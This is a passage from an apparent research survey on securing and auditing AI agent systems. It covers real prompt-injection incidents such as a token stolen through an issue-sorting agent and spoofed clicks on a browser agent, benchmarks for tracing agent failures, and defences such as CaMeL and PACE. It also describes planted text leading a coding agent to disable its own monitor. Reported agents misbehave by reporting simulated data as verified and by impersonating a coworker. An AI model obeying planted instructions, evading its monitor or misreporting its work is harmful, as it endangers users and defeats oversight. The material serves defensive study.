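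Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026 and published it on February 9, after trying several times to reach Cline. The company removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong publishing token, leaving the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed the agent OpenClaw on users' computers.

The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. According to Cline, the release contained no malicious code and nobody accessed users' data. An attacker could have used the same token to publish malicious code.

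The attacker probably used the sorting agent to get the token. Khan found failures in the nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3 that looked like cache tampering. He considers the agent the most obvious way in, but acknowledges that the attacker's first step is unclear. The AI Incident Database likewise describes the prompt injection as having "reportedly" happened, while the blog post that LWN quotes presents it as fact.

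The attack needed only one agent that read text from strangers and could run commands, and a cache it shared with a job that had far more privileges. A review of the agent's GitHub permissions would not have revealed this connection. Cline has since ruled out command tools for any future agent of this kind, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing tokens, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that verifies each release.

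### Attacks that don't need planted text

Some tools and integrations expose an agent to attack even if the model never obeys a hostile instruction. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it does not check that a person made the click (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another extension can fake the click with six lines of code and make the agent read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar. If the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode, this happens silently.

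A model that recognised every planted instruction would not prevent this attack, because the command appears to be a genuine request from the user. The problem is in the ordinary software that connects the user to the agent.

Another ordinary flaw affected older versions of a WhatsApp MCP server, which accepted local requests without a password or other proof of identity, according to *CVE-2026-46555* in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. Any program running under the same user account could therefore send WhatsApp messages in the user's name and send out files the user could open, such as private keys. Installing the server created this risk, even if the agent never used it.

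Salesloft's Drift is a chat product that companies can connect to Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens for these connections and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. They did not have to trick a language model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped them. Tokens that expired sooner or gave access to fewer records would have limited the damage.

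This breach shows how one integration can expose many organisations at once. Each customer had added only one connection, but the same supplier held the tokens for all of them. Counting the tools or agents inside any one company would not have revealed this shared risk.

### Attempts in ordinary web pages and emails

Criminals are also planting text for any agent that reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes phishing emails that another security company, Barracuda, found in October 2026, which targeted both human readers and their AI assistants. Criminals have begun to develop tools for these attacks, according to *Cybercriminals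 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

These discoveries make the outsider in the lamp shop example realistic, since the shop's agent reads mail from anyone. A hidden instruction on a website is evidence that someone attempted an attack, but it doesn't show whether the attack succeeded.

Planted text can also come from an established company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company used these prompts to combat abuse of its services and says it will stop. Limiting an agent to well-known providers would not necessarily have kept the prompts out.

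### Why incidents do not give a rate

Researchers cannot work out how risk grows with each added tool or agent, because no figures are available for how many systems of each kind are in use or how many of those have been breached.

The number of running MCP servers is uncertain. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports about 640 confirmed active servers on the public internet in July 2026, while an estimate from two months earlier put the number of MCP-related addresses at over 21,000. Neither figure includes servers that run only on a user's computer or inside a company's network.

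*How are AI agents used?* (2026) comes closer to measuring use by tracking downloads of 177,000 public MCP tools. But one download may serve thousands of users, and an automated system may download the same package every day without anyone using its tools. Downloads also don't show which tools are available to the same agent, or whether that agent hands work to other agents.

The number of successful attacks is just as uncertain. A victim may notice nothing if the agent steals a file and still completes the task, but the unauthorised Cline release was easy to discover because it appeared in a public registry. Researchers tend to study popular products and publish the attacks that worked, so a long list of demonstrations against one product may only mean that many people tested it.

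Incident counts can mislead when the number of deployed systems of each type is unknown. Suppose that eight of ten known breaches involved a single agent and two involved a team of agents. If 90% of deployed systems were single agents and the rest were teams, the breach rate would be more than twice as high for teams, even though single agents had more breaches.

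## Recorded runs: how hard it is to trace a fault

Supporters of simple architectures argue that they are easier to audit because there are fewer places to look for a fault, and the evidence partly supports this. With a single agent, an auditor doesn't have to work out which agent failed and usually has a shorter log to read. But a single agent's mistakes can also go unnoticed for many steps, and a well-designed handoff can leave a record that makes a fault easier to find. No study appears to have directly compared the effort of auditing one agent with that of auditing several.

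### Finding the step that caused the failure

Given the log of a failed run, the auditor has to identify which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this task failure attribution. A failed run often ends normally, without an error message. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports this for teams of agents, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) for single agents.

Most of this research uses the same definition. A step is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would have led to success. If several steps qualify, the auditor has to name the earliest:

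*i*\* = min {*i* : correcting step *i* turns failure into success}

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents counts the films that two rankings share. At step 12, one agent retrieves the correct table. At step 16, another makes the decisive error by overlooking *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth, and putting the eleventh film in its place. At step 19, the team answers five instead of six.

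The definition requires a guess about what would have happened and assumes that one correction would have been enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a second, independent fault in 34 of 95 failed runs. Fixing either fault alone might not have helped in those runs. People also disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently looked for the earliest point where a repair was possible. All three chose the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%.

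### How well language models trace faults

Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and others published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of expert agents for each task. Human experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

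The original methods had a language model read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. Newer methods reconstruct how information moved between steps. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the wrong answer to the steps that supplied it. They also look for loops in which agents make no progress. A model then considers up to four candidates and judges whether correcting each would have made the run succeed. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the highest step accuracy on CaptainAgent's logs.

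| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Step by step (2025) | 34% | 7% | 28% | 18% |
| Repeated halving (2025) | 36% | 7% | 30% | 17% |
| Error propagation (2026) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Influence graphs (2026) | 64% | 29% | 71% | 55% |

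On CaptainAgent's logs, all three original methods were worse than random guessing at finding the faulty step. Deng and colleagues have the best result on the two sets combined, identifying the right agent in 72% of runs and the exact step in 53%. Their method also comes within three steps of the error in 72% of runs. This narrows the search in a long log, but half of CaptainAgent's runs have ten steps or fewer, so a window of three steps either side, seven in total, covers most of a typical run.

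Magentic-One's logs are harder to trace and much longer, averaging 52 turns according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). The two systems also differ in their agents and tools, so the gap does not show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

Some of the labels are also questionable. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. A method that correctly identifies the crash as the cause could therefore lose points.

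### Why single-agent logs seem easy

A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, includes both single agents and teams. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run, introduced an error at a known step and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, leaving 12,326 with a known cause. On 300 of the text-based runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step of the error 80% of the time.

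The closest thing to a comparison of one agent with several is a remark in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated" (scores are already close to the maximum). This is weak evidence that single agents are easier to audit, since naming the responsible agent takes no skill when there is only one, and the faulty step may be easy to find because of how the researchers introduced the error.

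Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on two of the benchmark's systems, ALFAgent and smolagents. They trained a simple classifier that uses the words in each step's reasoning but cannot compare steps. It found the faulty step in 100% of ALFAgent's runs and 95% of smolagents' runs. In ALFAgent's logs, the recorded reasoning also stops at the introduced error in 310 of 311 runs, so a program could find the fault by checking where the reasoning stops, without analyzing the text.

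GPT-4.1, which had no training on these labels, found only 59% of ALFAgent's errors. Two smaller models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels found almost all of them, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of the errors that had been deliberately introduced but only 20% of those the agents made on their own.

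A single agent can also continue for many steps after a mistake, so removing handoffs would not remove the delay between an error and its symptoms. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. They also cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

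### How faults travelled in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues' main study, published in November 2026, followed faults through 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. All but seven runs came from Who&When. For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, where it began and how it spread. They sorted the places a fault could affect into six domains of state:

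| Domain | Example from the lamp shop | Faults that began there |
|---|---|---|
| Model and computing | The service that runs the model | 1 |
| Task and knowledge | The agent's belief about which order to refund | 71 |
| Tool interface | The format of a refund request | 10 |
| Environment | The order record | 2 |
| Coordination | The message to the refund agent | 11 |
| Human control | A staff member's approval | 0 |

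Suppose the first agent misreads order 1047 as 1074. The fault begins in that agent's knowledge of the task, enters the coordination domain when the agent writes to the refund agent, and reaches the tool interface when the refund agent requests the refund. Each reuse of the wrong number is a hop. In the 95 runs, the median number of hops between the fault and its visible symptom was five, with a range of two to eight. The fault crossed two domains in 42 runs and three or more in 43.

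Most faults began with an agent's own work. In 42% of runs, the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it invented a fact, a result or a value. Few faults began in handoffs, but the most common path was for one agent to pass a false belief in a message to another agent, which then acted on it.

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but nobody mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. For example, one agent checking distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying belief.

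The two main systems failed in different ways:

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 29 | 59 |
| Fault began with something an agent invented | 7% | 39% |
| Fault began when the system set up the task | 0% | 20% |
| Log contained evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| Someone or something flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median steps from fault to symptom | 18 | 5 |

CaptainAgent's manager sometimes gave its experts a garbled or different task, so they never received the user's actual question. An auditor could spot this by comparing the user's request with the manager's first message. Magentic-One's longer runs give an auditor more to read, but the auditor is also more likely to find evidence that contradicts the error.

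These results depend on the judgement of a language model, Claude, which annotated every run. There is no figure for how well its labels match those of people using the same instructions. For the 88 Who&When runs, Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of cases and earlier than the label in 42%. Some difference is expected, because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have saved the run, not the first sign of trouble. All 95 runs involved several agents, so the study does not show whether faults travel less far in a single agent.

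### Symptoms are a poor guide to causes

An auditor usually notices the symptom first, and a shared vocabulary helps people describe it. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and others published in 2025, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, or modes:

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
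| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The first version drew on seven systems and more than 200 tasks. Its human annotators refined the definitions over several rounds and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Repair or Resample?* reduced the taxonomy to four broader categories, and its three annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 when choosing the main category. High agreement among the people who developed a set of labels may not carry over to others who use them.

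Even when a failure's label is agreed, its original fault may be unclear. Wang and colleagues assigned the mode "checking incorrectly" to 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, made-up information in another 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread result in four and a faulty brief in two. A developer might address wrong decisions by improving the agent's planning, while a corrupted handoff needs a check on the message.

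Many of MAST's failure modes don't require a second agent. A single agent can disobey its task instructions, repeat steps or skip a check, and these were among the most common failures in Wang and colleagues' runs. But using a single agent does rule out some explanations for a fault, such as one agent ignoring another's input.

Systems whose agents don't share a workspace may need more failure categories. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures with no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

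### Handoffs that record each agent's answer

A handoff can help an auditor if it preserves what each agent concluded. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested this with a chain of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. The system checked each agent's output and passed it on in a fixed format.

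Comparing the three answers with the correct one shows who introduced, corrected or worsened an error. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three benchmarks. For AGIEval, a set of 263 exam questions, the published percentages work out to these counts over 2,104 runs:

| Agent | Wrong answers it corrected | Correct answers it spoiled | Answers wrong after its turn |
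|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 78 | 19 | 228 |

Barrak says the "vast majority" of unrecovered failures begin with the planner, but does not give a share. The counts imply a share of 87% to 92% on AGIEval, since the critic introduced the error in 19 of the 228 wrong final answers and the executor in at most 11.

The rule for assigning blame contributes to this result. If all three agents are wrong, the planner gets the blame, even when the question was too hard for any of them. We can't tell from the records whether the planner misled the others or they would have failed anyway. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives planners a smaller role. In the two hand-built systems it covers, failures cluster in early steps and are closely linked to the orchestrator's planning. Across its benchmark, however, agents that browse the web, edit code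 or do other practical work are responsible for about half of failures.

Barrak also credits structured handoffs with large gains in accuracy. On programming questions, a chain of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 61% to 98%. But most of this gain seems to have come before the first handoff. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 54% of the time when it answered alone and 96% of the time as the planner, which also had no help from another agent. Different instructions may therefore explain more of the improvement than the handoffs do.

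The structured chains that produce these records cost two to three times as much as a single model, and in the slowest cases the median response time rose from about two seconds to more than 20. Like Singh and Pawar's checks, the records depend on a list of correct answers, which a system in everyday use may not have.

### What makes an audit easier

Audit effort can mean the hours an auditor spends, the amount of log they have to read, or the chance of finding the fault in a fixed time. These studies mostly measure how often a program finds the fault, using logs from different systems doing different tasks, and none measures hours.

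A single agent leaves the auditor less to read. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a centrally coordinated team took about four times as many turns as a single agent. To judge whether an agent in a team acted reasonably, the auditor also has to know what that agent could see. Who&When's logs contain only what each agent produced. The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also records the context each agent had at every step, which makes the logs more complete but longer.

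A handoff can narrow the search for a fault. If the lamp shop's first agent must send an order number, an amount and the sentence in the mail that supports the refund, an auditor can check that message before reading anything else. If the message has order 1074 but the mail has 1047, the fault came before the handoff. If the message is right but the refund is wrong, the fault came after the handoff. A free-text message such as "please refund the lamp customer" gives the auditor much less to check.

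But the shop could get this record with a single agent by requiring it to fill in the same three fields before calling the refund tool. The log of that call would already show the order number. The benefit comes from recording a claim and its source at a point where someone can check them. Adding a second agent creates a natural place to do this, but it also adds messages in which the number could change.

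Researchers could test this directly by giving a single agent and a team the same task, tools and model, and introducing the same fault in both. Agents would have to write structured records in half of the single-agent runs and half of the team runs. Auditors who didn't know where the fault was would then search the logs for it, and the researchers would measure how long they took and how often they were right. This would separate the effect of the extra agents from the effect of better records.

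## Tests of defences that limit tools, data and messages

Structured handoffs can block attacks as well as help auditors. If the agent that reads the lamp shop's mail can pass on only an order number and an amount, an instruction hidden in the mail cannot reach the agent that issues refunds. In several tests, defences of this kind stopped nearly all attacks, even in systems with many tools and agents. But systems with these defences often complete fewer tasks, and builders also have to secure the software that enforces the limits.

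### Defence by instruction alone

The easiest defence is to add security rules to each agent's instructions. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a Google study, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) gave every agent in a coding assistant about 500 tokens of such rules. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.5% to 2.6%, but in 32 longer conversations, successful attacks fell only from 24 to 15. When direct requests failed, attackers disguised harmful requests as ordinary coding work.

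The rules made attacks slower and harder, but an attacker who kept talking still succeeded almost half the time. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, therefore recommends that limits on tools and actions be enforced outside the model's reasoning, where hostile text cannot override them.

### One model reads and another acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an agent into two models. One has the tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller here, carries values between them. In the lamp shop, it could work like this:

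1. A member of staff asks the system to handle the mail about the broken lamp.
2. The acting model plans the work without opening the mail, and asks the controller to fetch it.
3. The controller gives the mail to the reading model with a question, such as which order the customer means.
4. The reading model answers "1047". The controller stores the answer under a label, such as $order, and shows the acting model only the label.
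5. The acting model requests a lookup of $order, and the controller fills in the number when the tool runs.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to issue ten refunds, the reading model may obey it, but it has no refund tool. The acting model never receives the instruction. The attacker can at most make the reading model give a false answer.

This is one of six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. The Rule of Two has a similar aim, but it limits which abilities an agent may combine, while these designs control how text moves between parts of the system.

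| Design | How it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | The system cannot handle requests its designer did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Planted text can change the content of a planned call, such as the body of a mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | A hostile document can get itself misclassified |
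| Dual LLM | One model reads and another acts | The reading model can return a false value or private data |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Planted text can change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | A malicious request can still influence the first action |

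Fixing an agent's list of tools in advance does not always stop an attacker from misusing those tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two harmless commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Planted text could still lead the assistant to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the designs to ten kinds of application, but they analyse the risks without measuring attacks. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

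### What the reading model may pass on

The acting model sometimes needs information from the untrusted text. An agent that fixes bugs, for example, can do little without details from the bug report. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reading model pass on four types of value that leave no room for an instruction: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a fixed list. They also cap the length of any list of values, since a long one could encode a message.

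The tests used three agents. In the shopping agent, the reading model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10. In the scheduling agent, it turns a recipient's emails into time slots from a fixed list. In the bug-fixing agent, it reports the type of bug, the file number and the relevant lines.

| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
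|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Attack success rates were zero because the planted instruction had no way to reach the acting model. How much task performance drops depends on how much of the necessary information fits into numbers and lists. A meeting time fits, but a bug report loses the explanation that would have helped the agent repair the code.

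In the bug-fixing agent, a planning model that is never shown the bug report writes three repair plans in free text. A judge with access to the report picks the best plan but can return only its number. The plans are safe to pass on because no untrusted text influenced their wording.

Restricted values can still be false. A hostile review could make the reading model rate a bad lamp 10 out of 10, and a hostile email could make it return order 1074 or a refund of 800 euros. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this. The lamp shop would still have to check that the order belongs to the sender and that the refund is no more than the price.

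Other systems restrict the values further. In an example from *L3M* (2026), the reading model can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether a page describes a certain kind of bug, and the software turns any other reply into "unclear". *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and maximum for every number. It allows free text only if the user approves the proposed answer after seeing it alongside the question and the source. This is safer than sending the text unseen, but it depends on the user reading carefully.

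### Tracking where each value came from

Many tasks need a name, an address or a whole paragraph, which don't fit into restricted types. In Willison's 2023 design, the acting model can handle such text through a label without reading it, but an attacker may still control the text behind the label. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells an example from Google DeepMind's CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, but text planted there makes the reading model return the attacker's address instead. The acting model follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

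CaMeL addresses this by tracking data. The acting model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. An address taken from the notes is tagged untrusted, like the notes themselves. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow mail to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

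Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and a user who gets too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. The tags can also block harmless replies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent whose reading model has both an incoming email and some private notes when it drafts a reply. Planted text can make the model quote the notes in the reply. Tags prevent this leak, but they also block a reply that reveals nothing from the notes, because the interpreter treats anything computed from them as private.

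### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL often stops attacks, but it also prevents agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that on the AgentDojo benchmark none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in teams of agents that did industrial maintenance tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests used CaMeL without any policies on data, and the drop may be larger with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policies halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

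Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the acting model has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. For example, if the customer's email also asks the lamp shop to change her delivery address, a program written only for refunds has no step for that, whereas an ordinary agent would read the request and add a tool call.

Planning before seeing the data can also introduce errors. In several runs, a subagent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The parent had already written its program, which used the wrong data without detecting the mismatch. A defence against planted text can therefore make ordinary handoff mistakes harder to catch.

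The computing overhead depends on how often the acting model has to plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer's screen, reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL design that plans once and 29.6 times for a different design that calls the planner again at every step.

### Two channels for a handoff

A free-text handoff can undo this separation, as the job-applicant attack on CaMeL-protected agents showed. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a fix called multi-CaMeL, which splits each handoff into two channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving agent's acting model reads, and the other carries labelled values, which the agent's program can use but its acting model never reads. In the lamp shop, the instruction would be "Refund the order provided", and the order number would travel separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction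 that contains text from a tool's result, so the separation holds even if the sending model tries to include such text.

In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, multi-CaMeL stopped the few attacks that still succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered scores by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most of the loss therefore came from CaMeL itself rather than from securing the handoffs.

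The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues have not extended it to meshes or to agents that share memory. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing steps run. If the program issues a refund whenever the reading model reports a broken lamp, a customer who falsely claims that her lamp is broken will get the refund.

### Checking each call just before it runs

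Some newer defences let the agent plan as it goes and check each action just before it runs. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that inspecting a tool or skill before installation cannot always show whether it is safe. It gives the example of two mail skills with identical code but different written instructions. One tells the model to use a fixed template, and the other tells it to copy a password into the message. If inspection cannot distinguish the two, the software has to check the actual call.

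PACE makes two checks when the agent requests a call. The path check determines whether private data or untrusted text could influence a dangerous action. The authority check determines whether the user's original request permits this action on this target. Text from a web page or a tool cannot extend those permissions.

The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. These are the results on AgentDojo, where attack success is the rate for the most successful group of attacks:

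| Model | Attack success: none | Attack success: CaMeL | Attack success: PACE | Tasks completed: none | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Tasks completed: PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48% | 0.3% | 0% | 63% | 35% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% | 28% | 5% | 76% | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 36% | 8% | 74% | 57% | 72% |

PACE allowed fewer attacks than CaMeL and reduced task completion far less. But CaMeL's high attack rates on two of the models are hard to reconcile with the rate of zero reported in *SecureClaw*. The studies used different setups and counting methods, so a single figure for CaMeL is a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

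Li and colleagues also tested PACE with different parts switched on and off, using Qwen and a smaller set of cases. The full version includes a third component that reduces needless refusals.

| Version | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
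| Both checks | 0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped attacks by blocking nearly everything. The authority check provided most of the useful protection, and adding the path check to it made almost no difference here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the full combination provides a security benefit its parts lack. In this smaller set, PACE halved the number of tasks completed on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, but on the full benchmarks it lowered the completion rate by at most three percentage points.

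The tested version also lacks PACE's full guarantee. If the authority check approves a call that the path check blocked, this version can restore the call, which may leave an untrusted path open. In a test with attacks revised after each failure, attacks succeeded against none of 30 targets, compared with 21 without a defence. With so few targets, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 11%.

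In *CapLite* (2026), the agent commits to all the calls that change something before it reads any results, but it can adapt its lookups as it learns more. For fields such as a recipient or an amount, it accepts only values from the user's own request. Planted text therefore cannot add a payment or redirect one to an account the user did not name, though it can influence the wording of a message.

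This works well when the user types "refund order 1047, 80 euros", but badly when the lamp shop's staff just tell the agent to deal with the new mail, because the order number then comes from a stranger's email.

### Four measures in a system of six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tested a combination of simpler measures in a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs five agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 hostile texts for each type. Although every agent's instructions told it to reject unauthorised requests, at least one attack made four of the six agents act outside their permitted roles.

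The researchers then added four measures:

- **Signed messages:** each message between agents has a cryptographic signature and a record of where it came from.
- **Sanitised boundaries:** a filter checks the format and length of every message and looks for instructions in it.
- **Scoped tools:** the infrastructure lets each agent call only the tools its role needs.
- **Anomaly detection:** a separate agent watches for unusual patterns of messages.

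The last column averages the results over the 14 types of attack.

| Measure | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Attacks through the orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Sanitised boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
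| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that combining the defences cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the rates for the four categories average 3.2%. On either figure, the combination did far better than any single defence. Sanitising the boundaries had the largest effect on its own. Scoped tools had the smallest, because an attacker can still do harm with the tools an agent legitimately has. They did stop every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, a limit that selective loading of tools does not set.

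The effect of signed messages is larger than signatures alone would seem to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, so it should stop forgeries but do little against harmful messages from a genuine agent that has obeyed planted text. The record of each message's origin may account for the rest of the effect, but the study does not separate the two.

The filter also wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages. If these errors are independent, a job with 15 messages has about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. The measures added only 0.2 seconds to a job of nearly five seconds, but the study does not report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed.

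These results all come from one six-agent system and three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers revised the hostile texts to get past the agents' instructions, but not the four new measures. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that tests with fixed attacks often greatly overstate how well a defence works against attackers who adapt, although some defences that restrict an agent's actions remained effective.

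### The defences are also code

The reading model, the interpreter, the filter and the monitoring agent all add parts to the system, but they can still reduce the attack surface overall because they close more paths than they open. A flaw in one of them can reopen those paths, and so can a setting that an attacker can change.

Garby and colleagues found two such flaws in CaMeL, the first in how the interpreter tags values. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never tags the marker as secret. The program can then send the marker to an outsider and reveal that the balance is high.

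The second flaw is outside the interpreter, in ordinary code that retries a program after it fails. An attacker who can tell whether the policy blocked an attempt can learn one yes-or-no fact about secret data, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues show that these leaks are possible, but not how often an attacker could cause them. Multi-CaMeL does not retry, so it avoids the second flaw, but it still has the first.

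An agent may also be able to switch off its own protection. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a coding agent with a monitor that blocks a dangerous command. Text planted in a source file leads the agent to change a setting. The monitor permits the change, and the new setting allows the command. Rehberger found similar flaws in Amp and GitHub Copilot. One fix is to keep the settings where the agent cannot write to them.

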